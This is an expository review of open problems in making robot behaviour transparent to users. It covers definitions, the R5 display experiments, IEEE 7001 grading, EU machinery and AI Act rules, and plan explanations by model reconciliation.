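# Open problems in making robot behaviour transparent to users across settings

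## What robot transparency means and what has been tried

Robot transparency is honest, relevant information about why a robot acts as it does, given in a form its audience can understand. Researchers in human-robot interaction have worked on it since at least the early 2000s, mostly on service robots, which do useful tasks for people outside factory production, in homes, shops, hospitals or streets. Their experiments show that a designer can make one robot easier to understand for one group of people doing one task. Researchers don't yet know whether the same methods work for other people, places and robots.

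Suppose a home robot clears the dinner table but leaves one cup behind. The owner wants to know why it left the cup and whether it will do the same tomorrow. A visiting grandparent with a hand near the cup is a bystander, someone near the robot who neither owns nor operates it, and mostly cares where the arm is going next. A repair technician, called after this has happened several times, wants the execution log, the robot's time-stamped record of what it sensed, decided and did. Saying "I left the cup because it was still full" might satisfy the owner, but it would come too late for the grandparent and tell the technician very little about which part of the robot to check.

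Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, built this difference between audiences into their draft definition of transparency for an engineering standard, now IEEE 7001. They define transparency as the transfer of information to a particular person, in a form and at a level of detail meaningful to that person. The information must be about the causes of what the robot did. It can come from the designers as well as the robot, so a good manual counts. It must also be honest, which rules out a reassuring but false story about the cup.

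### Explanation, legibility and mental models

An explanation answers, in words or pictures, a question about what a robot did, will do or can do, and why. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on philosophy and the social sciences, treats why-questions as contrastive, meaning that the person asking has an alternative in mind. "Why did you leave the cup?" may mean "Why the cup and not the plate?" or "Why leave it instead of asking me?", and these need different answers. The paper also uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between asking "how come?" and asking "what for?". The first question is about a cause, such as a camera that cannot pick out clear glass, and the second is about a purpose, such as following a rule about unfinished drinks. A robot that left the cup because it could not see the glass had no purpose in leaving it, so any answer it gave to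 "what for?" would be made up.

Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa give the example of a robot and a person clearing a dining table. Two objects remain, and the person watches the robot's reach, works out which object it is going for and takes the other. To make its goal clear, the arm may have to swing wide of the direct path, away from the object it is not reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore separate legibility from predictability, which is how well a movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The direct path is the predictable one, but it can leave the person guessing until the last moment.

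A mental model is what a person believes about how a robot works and what it will do. Designers can only influence it indirectly, and features that weren't meant to convey information influence it too. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), a study of three domestic robots, builds on the finding that people credit a robot with more mental capacities the more human it looks. A grandparent who sees a face on the robot may conclude that it forgot the cup and expect a reminder to help. Explanations and legible movement are both meant to make a robot transparent, and we can check whether they worked by looking at the user's mental model.

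Researchers do not use this vocabulary consistently. *A Literature Survey of How to Convey Transparency in Co-Located Human–Robot Interaction* (Schött, Amin and Butz, 2023) reviewed 71 papers, of which about half used the word "transparency" and only 22 defined the concept they were studying. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) collects some of the definitions in use. Under one, transparency is "essentially the opposite of unpredictability"; under another, it is the robot's offering of explanations. A robot could easily offer explanations and still be unpredictable.

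Some of the definitions are incompatible. Winfield and colleagues treat explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, nearly reverse this, with transparency covering what a robot does and how, and explainability adding why. The meaning of "legibility" has also broadened. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, apply it to lights, speech and gestures, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies it to whole plans, as judged by an observer whose mental model of the robot may be wrong. *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025) points out a mismatch with AI research outside robotics, where "transparency" often refers to published code or documentation of training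 data. Two studies can therefore both report better transparency but have measured different things.

### Modular robots and vision-language-action models

How transparent a robot can be depends on how it is built. A modular robot runs perception, planning and movement as separate programs that pass readable data to each other. When such a robot clears a dinner table, the perception program uses the camera image to list the objects and their positions, such as two plates, a fork and a cup. The planning program turns this list and the owner's instruction into steps, such as picking up a plate and carrying it to the sink. The movement program turns each step into joint motion. If the robot leaves the cup behind, a technician can compare the records. If the cup is missing from the list, the fault is in perception. If the cup is listed but the plan has no step for it, the fault is in planning.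 If the plan includes that step, the arm or gripper probably failed.

Readable steps can also help the owner. In the *SHRIMP* (2026) user study, which included tasks such as cleaning a table, participants rated the system as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit the robot's planned steps than when the plan was hidden. Nineteen participants said that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan, and one used the breakdown to describe a particular step better in the next instruction. These are participants' own judgements, though, and the ability to edit the steps may have contributed to the higher ratings.

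A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), one advantage of VLAs is that they eliminate the "complex interconnection" of separate planning modules. The technician was looking for the fault in those connections.

OpenVLA, an openly available model that Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, shows what takes their place:

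1. Two image-processing networks turn the camera picture into numbers.
2. A small connecting network converts those numbers into a form that a language model can take in alongside the written instruction.
3. The language model produces seven codes in place of words. They stand for the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand, and each code picks one of 256 possible values.
4. The robot converts the codes into a small movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

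This process never has to produce a written statement that there is a cup. A log of its inputs and outputs would contain pictures, the instruction and a long list of small movements.

VLAs are attractive because they can handle a wide range of tasks. Hochedel and Lalonde summarise the usual argument that modular systems are easier to interpret and control but tend to handle only the tasks their engineers foresaw. They also tried OpenVLA and a faster successor on a real industrial arm, and traced the arm's unstable behaviour partly to coordinate conventions, timing, image preparation and training data coverage, all of which lie outside the network. Even a perfect account of the network's internal workings could therefore miss the reason for the robot's behaviour with the cup.

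*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes most VLAs as black boxes but lists partial remedies, including models that write out reasoning steps a user can correct, models that draw a picture of the next subgoal, and probes that translate the network's internal activity into readable states. Wulff and colleagues trained a model to produce a sentence about its next step together with the movement codes. Its movements were slightly more accurate when it produced the codes before the sentence. That order gives some reason to ask whether such a sentence is a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects the process that produced the action, or only sounds right.

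### The live-display experiments

An early attempt to measure how transparency affects untrained people used a robot far simpler than any VLA. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson reported a pilot with an online video in *What Does the Robot Think?* (2016), then added in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017) an experiment with the robot physically present. They were interested in unplanned encounters, where people meet a robot they haven't trained to work with.

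The robot, R5, was a cheap tracked vehicle that roamed a pen looking for humans. Six "drives" governed it, in order of priority: sleep to save the battery, protect the motors, look ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid an imminent collision, and roam. Sensor readings or elapsed time triggered each drive, and more urgent drives could interrupt less urgent ones. The planning program reported every element of the plan as it ran, and display software drew the drives as a diagram and highlighted each as it became active. Viewers therefore saw the decision process itself rather than a generated explanation of it.

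The researchers divided 45 people into two groups for the online experiment, matching the groups as far as possible on gender and number of programmers. Both groups watched about five minutes of video of R5 moving among obstacles and interacting with a researcher, and one group's video also showed the live diagram. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group an answer came from, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, so each participant's total could range from 0 to 6. The total left out a fourth question, about why the robot kept stopping, because it turned out to be ambiguous.

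The second experiment ran for three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched R5 in its pen. The researchers turned on a large screen showing the diagram for some periods and turned it off for others. They reworded the question about stopping and included it in the analysis again, but still reported the total on a scale of 0 to 6.

| Measure | Video only (22 people) | Video with display (23) | In person, display off (28) | In person, display on (27) |
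|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description, 0 to 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence, 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in accuracy was large and statistically significant both times. Among people who saw only the video, two thirds said they understood what the robot was trying to do (second row), but their descriptions averaged less than a third of the available points. In that experiment the display nearly doubled accuracy but hardly changed the share who claimed to understand, so a study that only asked people whether they understood would have missed this gain.

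Online viewers who saw the display were also more likely to say the robot was thinking, although Wortham and colleagues had expected that seeing the mechanism would make people less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. The difference was barely significant online and not significant in person. The display also did not prevent wild errors. One viewer with a technical degree supposed the robot was making a 3D map, and "thought it might be going to throw something into the bucket".

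These results have several limitations. Participants only watched R5; they did not give it a task, predict its next move or decide when to step in. Viewers could read the drive labels, one of which named the detection of humans, so some of the improvement may come from reading the answer off the screen. That is a fair use of a display, but it is weaker evidence that they could have predicted what R5 would do in a new situation. At the science centre, visitors' group depended on when they arrived, and those who saw the display were on average eight years younger. Finally, a diagram of R5's six drives fits on one screen, but a network that maps images directly to movements has no comparable structure to draw.

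*Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, added online experiments with the same robot and larger, more international groups. Wortham again found significant gains, but accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any experiment. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its decisions aloud and found an improvement comparable to that from the screen. Speech also made people who watched the video much more confident that they understood, which led Wortham to suggest that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

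### Which channels researchers have tried, and on whom

Screens and speech are the most common channels across the field. Schött and colleagues limited their survey to people who share a space with the robot, excluding teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. They counted 24 papers that used text and 20 that used speech. Fifteen used colour, including screen highlights and coloured markers laid over the robot, and 12 used motion, including gesture and gaze. Six used touch, such as vibration, and none used sounds other than speech. Only 14 combined channels. In 31 papers, the explanation came from something outside the robot, such as a separate monitor, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a home.

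These counts record what researchers tried but give little evidence of what worked. Only about a third of the surveyed studies measured understanding, mostly by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand the behavior of the robot". That kind of question would have missed the effect of R5's display on video viewers. Kim and Hinds did measure understanding, and found that people understood the robot less when it explained itself. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019), an earlier review of 32 papers, found that direct comparisons between channels often showed no significant difference, and that hardly any studies had tested one method across several scenarios.

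Schött and colleagues sorted the papers in their survey by channel, purpose and measure, so readers have to check each study to find out who took part. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a similar service for the first test of their transparency questionnaire. Schreiter and colleagues compared signal lights with a combination of speech, gaze and gesture, using 100 online respondents and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich, whom they describe as keenly interested in technology. Some studies in the survey worked with children. But most people in these larger experiments were new to the robot and saw it for only a few minutes, often on a screen. They most resemble the visiting grandparent, although unlike the grandparent they had come to look at a robot. These experiments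 did not include owners after six months of use or technicians working with the log.

Proposals for improving on these results fall into four groups. The first would require disclosures on every robot, the second would fit explanations to each user, the third would rely on readable movement and shared signals, and the fourth would have robots answer questions about themselves. Their supporters disagree about whether a robot's account of itself is true and whether findings transfer from one group, task, place or robot to another. They also disagree about whether transparency leads to correct reliance, in which people accept a robot's action when it is right and step in when it is wrong, and whether makers will build any of this into the robots they sell.

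## The case for required disclosures on every robot

Supporters of required disclosures want every robot to meet a common minimum of transparency, regardless of who made it or who is near it. Their first argument is that buyers cannot see how transparent a robot is when they choose one. Someone shopping for a home robot can compare prices, battery life and how much the arm can lift, but cannot see whether the robot keeps an execution log. Few buyers will think to ask until the robot has broken something.

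People also overestimate how well they understand a robot, as many online viewers of R5 did when they watched it without the live display. A buyer who makes this mistake has no reason to demand a display or a better manual. The visiting grandparent, who neither chose the robot nor paid for it, has even less influence. A maker competing for customers gains little by spending money on signals for visitors.

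Waiting for complaints before requiring disclosures would not work, because some kinds of transparency cannot be added later. For example, if a robot kept no log, nobody can produce one after an accident. Winfield and colleagues say that designers have to build transparency in.

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI included transparency, more than included any other principle. But the guidelines define it vaguely and in different ways, so buyers can't use them to compare robots. If one maker advertises a robot that explains itself and another advertises one that records everything, a hospital choosing between them needs a single scale that covers both claims.

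Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, made an early official attempt to set a minimum in its Principles of Robotics, which Winfield and colleagues describe as the first national-level policy on AI. The fourth principle forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". This protects people from believing that a robot is alive or cares about them, but it does very little for the owner with the leftover cup. A metal arm on a wheeled base is obviously a machine, so it satisfies the principle without explaining anything it does.

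### How IEEE 7001 grades a robot

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary engineering standard issued by IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Its introduction states the general principle that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did, and the standard is meant to turn that principle into something an assessor can check. The standard's scope is very broad and, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, includes care robots, self-driving vehicles, chatbots and software for medical diagnosis.

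The standard divides the people who need information into five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Repair technicians do not have their own group. The drafters counted maintainers among the people who would apply the standard, but a technician could also use a log kept for investigators.

Each group has its own scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the most that the drafters thought achievable. They chose five levels as a compromise between having enough steps to be useful and keeping the steps noticeably different. They used the levels both to describe good existing robots and to push designers further. Level 1 generally requires something that a well-designed robot already has or that its maker could easily add. Higher levels are more demanding, and some required techniques that were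 still research topics in 2021.

Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of the levels for two of the groups. They were describing the draft standard, so the published wording may differ in detail. But the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the final standard kept the five groups and five levels.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
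|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder that can play back the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action on request | The log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
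| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

When the robot leaves a full cup on the table, a level 1 manual helps the owner only if it mentions full cups. At level 3 the owner can ask the robot why it left the cup, and at level 4 whether it would leave a half-empty glass tomorrow. An investigator could see from the log at level 3 that the robot decided to skip the cup, and at level 4 why it did.

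A robot at level 4 for investigators must also meet levels 1 to 3, but the user levels are independent, so a maker can offer a simulation and leave out the plain manual. An assessor therefore has to list each user level that a robot meets, and a higher number does not always mean that the user gets more.

The scale for the general public begins with the computer scientist Toby Walsh's "Turing Red Flag" rule. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person and to an old British law that required someone to carry a red flag ahead of motor vehicles. Under the rule, designers should make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The next level adds warnings and information about the data the robot collects, since its cameras may well record people who never agreed to be recorded.

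At every level, the assessor gives a pass or fail based on whether the required property is demonstrably present, and does not grade how well the maker has done it. IEEE 7001 does not prescribe how to build the feature. The drafters wanted definitions general enough for every autonomous system but precise enough for a yes-or-no answer, and they describe combining the two as one of the difficulties of writing the standard.

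Neural networks were another difficulty for the working group, which asked whether a system is transparent if we can inspect every part of it and still not understand the behaviour that emerges. Winfield and colleagues leave this question open, but it matters a good deal for a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA's camera images and movement codes are easy to store, so it should be able to meet level 2 for investigators. Level 4 requires the reasons for high-level decisions, which a VLA may never represent in a form that a log could store.

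A robot complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a suitable user manual alone would be enough. The drafters warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and want makers to report the level for each group. They leave the choice of an adequate level to an ethical risk assessment, for which they recommend BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. IEEE 7001 therefore provides the shared scale that required disclosures need, but a lawmaker or a large buyer would still have to set the minimum.

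### Two fictional robots

Winfield and colleagues work through two invented examples. The first, RoboTED, is an internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot that runs on remote servers, and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. They give it a System Transparency Assessment, which grades an existing design. The second, nextVac, is a company that makes domestic robot vacuum cleaners and wants to sell a new model to hospitals and care homes. For the new model they write a System Transparency Specification, which sets transparency levels before anyone designs the product.

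| Group | RoboTED: level reached and evidence | nextVac: level required and means |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents; an online visual guide for parents and children | 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance; an online visual guide for operators and managers |
| General public | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes | 1 and 2: an obviously mechanical design, with lights and sounds for current activity; visible cues to where the sensors are; public information on stored data |
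| Safety certifiers | 2: a toy-safety certificate; descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: safety certificates and the same kind of descriptions, plus a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2: a data log | 3: a data log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment that they can consult | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and full audit trails |

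RoboTED's grades depend on an earlier ethical risk assessment, which identified physical hazards, such as tripping over the bear, and psychological ones. A child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares, and both child and parents might trust it too much. The original design had no data log, which would have made accidents nearly impossible to investigate. The assessment recommended adding one, and the level 2 grade for investigators is based on the assumption that the maker did. For users, the level 1 manual has to explain the psychological risks and how to reduce them, and show parents how to guard against hacking and check that personal data has been deleted.

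The grade for the general public looks too high. Walsh's rule requires a robot to identify itself at the start of any interaction, but RoboTED does so only when it starts up or wakes, so a friend who joins the game later would miss the announcement. A child can also know that the bear is a robot and still believe that it loves them, which is the deception the risk assessment identified. A summary of the assessment on Robohub, a robotics news site, gives "RoboTED needs to sleep now" as an example of a function the assessment suggested. This may well get a child to put the bear down, but a small child could also take it to mean that the bear is tired.

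The company in the nextVac case visits hospitals and care homes, talks to staff and cleaning contractors, and writes down a level for each group. It uses the levels to draft a product design, puts the design through an ethical risk assessment, and repeats the process until the design is workable. It also has to justify what it leaves out. It decides against question-answering functions at user levels 3 and 4 because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It stops at level 3 for investigators for the same reason, and because the robot does not learn. A hospital could read these reasons and disagree with them, which it could not do if the company gave none. Whether patients would understand the lights is a separate problem, which belongs with standard signals.

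Both examples come from the people who wrote the standard, and both robots are simple enough to make the grading easy. A real product would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published an IEEE 7001 assessment of one. The nearest case is *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, in which McGinn, Scott and colleagues used BS 8611 and a planning tool called the ethics canvas. Winfield co-wrote the paper, so the team knew about IEEE 7001. The IEEE Standards Association also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency. Companies may have graded their own robots privately, but buyers can't use private grades to compare robots.

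### What European machinery law requires

European law will soon require some robots to tell people what the robots are about to do. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, lists mandatory health and safety requirements in Annex III. Under section 1.1.6, on ergonomics (consolidated text of 29 May 2026), makers must reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account a list of principles.

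The last principle on that list covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, makers must adapt these machines to respond appropriately to people, for instance through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. They must also make sure operators get clear information about the machine's planned actions, including "what it is going to do and why".

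Section 1.1.6 requires a robot to indicate what it is about to do and why. Requiring a reason is striking in a safety law, and it goes well beyond a flashing light. But the duty covers only planned actions. The table-clearing robot would have to indicate that it was about to reach for the fork and give the reason, but section 1.1.6 would not require it to answer the owner's question about the cup, which is asked after the event.

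The duty to communicate plans also applies only to operators, whom the European Union defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. This includes the owner and the technician. The grandparent with a hand near the cup is an "exposed person", the annex's term for someone wholly or partly inside a danger zone. Exposed persons get other protections. If the operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty, and the machine can start with someone inside it, the machine must give a warning sound or light before it starts and leave people time to get away. The grandparent would then know that the arm was about to move, but not where.

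Other parts of the annex weaken the duty further. Most requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and a cup left on a table poses little hazard. The annex also accepts that the state of the art may put some objectives out of reach, in which case the maker has to get as close to them as possible. The maker of a VLA-driven robot could argue that nobody yet knows how to extract the real reason for an action from the network. The Regulation also does not define "self-evolving". The term presumably covers a robot that keeps learning in the owner's kitchen, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose network learned everything at the factory and has not changed since.

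The Regulation also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines to allow recording of data about safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. This record resembles the IEEE log for investigators, but it may be used only to show a national authority, in response to a reasoned request, that the machine meets the annex's requirements. The provision gives the owner no right to see the data.

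The law's requirements for manuals are its closest match to the IEEE 7001 scale. Makers must supply clear instructions in a language that users can easily understand, and safety information on paper if non-professionals are likely to use the machine. This nearly meets level 1 for users, but the law defines instructions mainly in terms of proper use and precautions, while IEEE 7001 requires an account of how the robot behaves in different circumstances.

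All this applies from 20 January 2027, when the Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Robots lawfully placed on the market before that date can stay on sale.

### Whether home robots fall outside the law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use", other than electrically operated furniture, insofar as they come under either the directive on electrical equipment within certain voltage limits or the directive on radio equipment. Radio equipment includes anything with Wi-Fi. A connected robot vacuum cleaner clearly fits the exclusion, so section 1.1.6 probably doesn't apply to the most common home robots.

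A mobile robot with arms is harder to classify. It will usually have Wi-Fi, so its status depends on whether it is a household appliance, a term the Regulation does not define either. The robot does household chores and is sold for homes, which favours the exclusion, but a machine that walks around and lifts things next to people creates the sort of hazard that machinery law exists to address. The Regulation does not exclude consumer products as a class, since its first article names consumers among the people it protects. The text does not settle the matter, but a maker planning to sell such a robot in 2027 would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

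The intended place of use can determine whether the Regulation applies to otherwise similar machines. It would probably not cover nextVac's domestic cleaners, but it would cover the hospital model because that model is not intended for domestic use. But the hospital model would probably be exempt from the duty to communicate its plans, because it does not learn.

### What the safety standards leave out

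Makers commonly demonstrate that a machine meets Annex III by following harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose. So in practice, standards may determine what "comprehensible" means. Existing robot standards offer little help. *ARC*, a 2026 proposal for governing deployed robots, reviews the main ones from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): ISO 10218 (2025 edition) for industrial robots, ISO 13482 for personal care robots, and a draft for mobile robots that have to balance actively. These standards deal with matters such as collision forces, emergency stops and limits on movement. They do not test whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction, recognise the limits of its authority or decide when to decline to act.

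*ARC* proposes its own scheme to fill this gap, so its account may be biased towards finding one, but its description of the standards is specific enough to check. A robot could pass every collision test and still give its owner no idea why it ignored an instruction. For humanoid and legged robots, even the physical standards are late. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a guide written for *Robot Magazine* looked at five ISO texts meant to cover these robots' safety and found that none had yet been published. Makers of these robots will probably have to interpret section 1.1.6 for themselves at first.

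### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act is much closer to the British principle and the Turing Red Flag. It requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, summarising the European Commission's guidelines, lists humanoid robots, companion devices, chatbots and voice assistants among the examples. The rule applies only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI, which excludes simple rule-based replies.

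The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission (2026) confirmed shortly beforehand. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several other deadlines, which has caused some confusion. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

- 2 August 2026 for most of the Act, including the duty to disclose an AI
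- 2 December 2026 for marking AI-generated content, where the system was on the market before August
- 2 December 2027 for high-risk AI in listed areas of use
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products

Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, notes that the disclosure duty does not apply where the AI's involvement is "obvious" to the person concerned. It may not be obvious with a talking teddy bear or a very lifelike humanoid, so disclosure is useful there. With most home robots, people can see that they are dealing with a machine but are still unsure what it will do next. If a worker in another city is teleoperating a home robot, the family may also want to know that a person is watching, and an announcement that the robot uses AI would not tell them.

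The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, complicates the rules for robots that count as machinery. It moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where only a short list of articles applies to high-risk systems, and Article 50 is not on that list. For machinery, a system is broadly high-risk if it serves as a safety component or is itself the regulated product. Software that merely assists the user or adds convenience is not a safety component.

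Read literally, this change would apply different rules to parts of one robot. The disclosure duty would not cover a high-risk system that detects people and stops the arm, but it would still cover a separate chatbot in the same robot. A single network that both talks and controls the arm would be harder to classify. The change would not affect a home robot that is exempt from the Machinery Regulation as a household appliance, so that robot would still have to disclose that it is an AI if it interacts with people. This is a little odd, since the home robot might have to disclose that it is an AI but not what it plans to do, while a learning robot in a hospital might have to do the reverse.

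The European Union still intends to apply the other requirements for high-risk AI to machines. Under the amendments reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments leave section 1.1.6 unchanged, and the list of articles that the new requirements must reflect again omits Article 50. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety, points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission could define "comprehensible", or require plans to be communicated to everyone within reach of the arm, not only to operators.

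### Whether a feature that passes helps anyone understand

The main objection to a scale like IEEE 7001 is that its levels depend on whether a feature exists, not on whether it helps anyone understand the robot. Two robots could both provide the feature level 3 calls for, with a button that explains their last action, even if one explanation helps the owner predict what the robot will do tomorrow and the other only lists software modules. Kim and Hinds found that an explanation can even make things worse.

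The drafters anticipated much of this. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not make a robot's actions completely transparent and can make people overconfident. They report that the working group disagreed about whether a raw log is enough or the robot should put the information in context, since a robot can introduce errors when it interprets its own behaviour. They also found it hard to write requirements without knowing what people would want the transparency for.

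They reply first that their definition of transparency requires information in a form that is meaningful to the person, so a list of module names arguably should not pass. They also argue that understanding depends heavily on how makers present information, and that an assessor can check the presentation. Finally, they say an honest assessment is valuable even when it exposes gaps, and especially when the robot relies on machine learning.

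The last of these points answers a different complaint, that many robots cannot reach the higher levels. The appeal to the definition is more relevant, but it relies heavily on the assessor, who has to judge what is meaningful to an owner without watching an owner use the robot. Neither worked example includes a test with owners. RoboTED passes level 1 for users because its manual explains the risks of addiction and misplaced trust, whether or not any parent reads it.

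The objection is much weaker for accident investigators. They are experts with time and tools, and their usual problem is that the data does not exist, so almost any log of a robot's decisions is useful to them. Two assessors are also likely to agree on whether a robot has such a log. The objection is also weaker for self-identification, at least for adults, because the message is simple. It is strongest for users at levels 3 and 4, where the feature is meant to improve a person's mental model.

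A standard could address this by including a test with people. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a ready-made questionnaire in English, German and Italian, which covers how explainable, legible and predictable a robot seems, and what they call meta-understanding. But it measures perceived transparency, so it has the same weakness as asking people whether they understand. A better model is to mark people's descriptions for accuracy, as in the R5 experiments. That would cost makers more than a checklist, and the result would depend on who they recruited.

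Regulators could require a log and self-identification now, without waiting for such a test, and check only that the robot has both features. For a "why" button, they could ask the maker to show that owners who use it get better at predicting what the robot will do next.

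## The case for fitting explanations to each user

Researchers who want robots to fit explanations to the user argue that a "why" button that gives everyone the same answer will fail some of the people who press it. People usually ask why when a robot surprises them, and it surprises them because their beliefs differ from the information its planner used. A good explanation resolves this difference, so it has to depend on the person as well as the robot.

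Suppose the home robot has to clear the table but may not move a cup with a drink in it, so it leaves one cup behind. The owner set this rule but thinks the cup is empty. The visiting grandparent can see that the cup is full but doesn't know the rule. If the robot tells the owner about the rule and the grandparent about the drink, it tells each of them something true that they already know.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called an explanation that ignores the listener's beliefs a "soliloquy". They accepted that a soliloquy may suit an expert debugging the robot, but not most other people. Their alternative, model reconciliation, compares the robot's information with the user's beliefs to calculate what to say.

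### The smallest set of corrections

In this method, a model describes a task by listing the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, with each action's cost, required conditions and effects. The robot plans with one model, and the user has another, which may be incomplete or wrong. If the robot's plan has the lowest cost in its own model but not in the user's, the user will wonder why the robot didn't do something else.

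An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model. Write U for the user's model, E for the corrections, p for the robot's plan and C for the cost of a plan, which is infinite if the plan would fail. The explanation is complete if, for every other plan q,

C(p, U + E) ≤ C(q, U + E)

Once the user accepts the corrections to their model, no other plan looks better than the robot's. The smallest set of corrections that achieves this is the minimally complete explanation. A program can find it by trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on, working out the best plan each time. Every correction must match the robot's own model, so the program cannot justify a plan with a claim that contradicts the robot's own data.

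Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive off, so tucking looks like a wasted step. Telling the user only that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan look right.

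But this short explanation no longer suffices if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. The user thinks lowering the torso takes a separate step, so the plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind, the monotonic explanation, which stays valid whatever else the user learns from the robot's model. For Fetch, it contains two facts, that tucking lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso.

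The method was tested on standard planning puzzles, with parts of the robot's model deleted to imitate a user who didn't know them. In a block-stacking puzzle with ten deletions, the shortest explanations needed two or three corrections and the monotonic ones three to five. The reduction was much smaller in a delivery puzzle, where the shortest explanations needed four or five of the five possible corrections. For one block puzzle, the search took 18 seconds with three differences between the models and nearly two hours with ten, which is too long for a user waiting for an answer. Faster computers and approximate searches help, but search time grows exponentially with the number of differences.

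People can use explanations of this kind. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, reports two studies based on a search of a damaged building. In the first, 22 people explained a route to a teammate with an outdated map. Those who only had to convince the teammate mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

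In the second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who requested an explanation then judged correctly, whether they got the full list of differences or a shorter version. Participants also seemed to divide into people who requested explanations very readily and people who did not, which is some evidence that robots should at least adjust how much they explain to each user.

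The second study was an easy test of the method, however, because the researchers had drawn the outdated maps themselves and so knew exactly what each participant had wrong. They also didn't compare tailored explanations with a well-written general one, which is the comparison most needed to make the case for tailoring.

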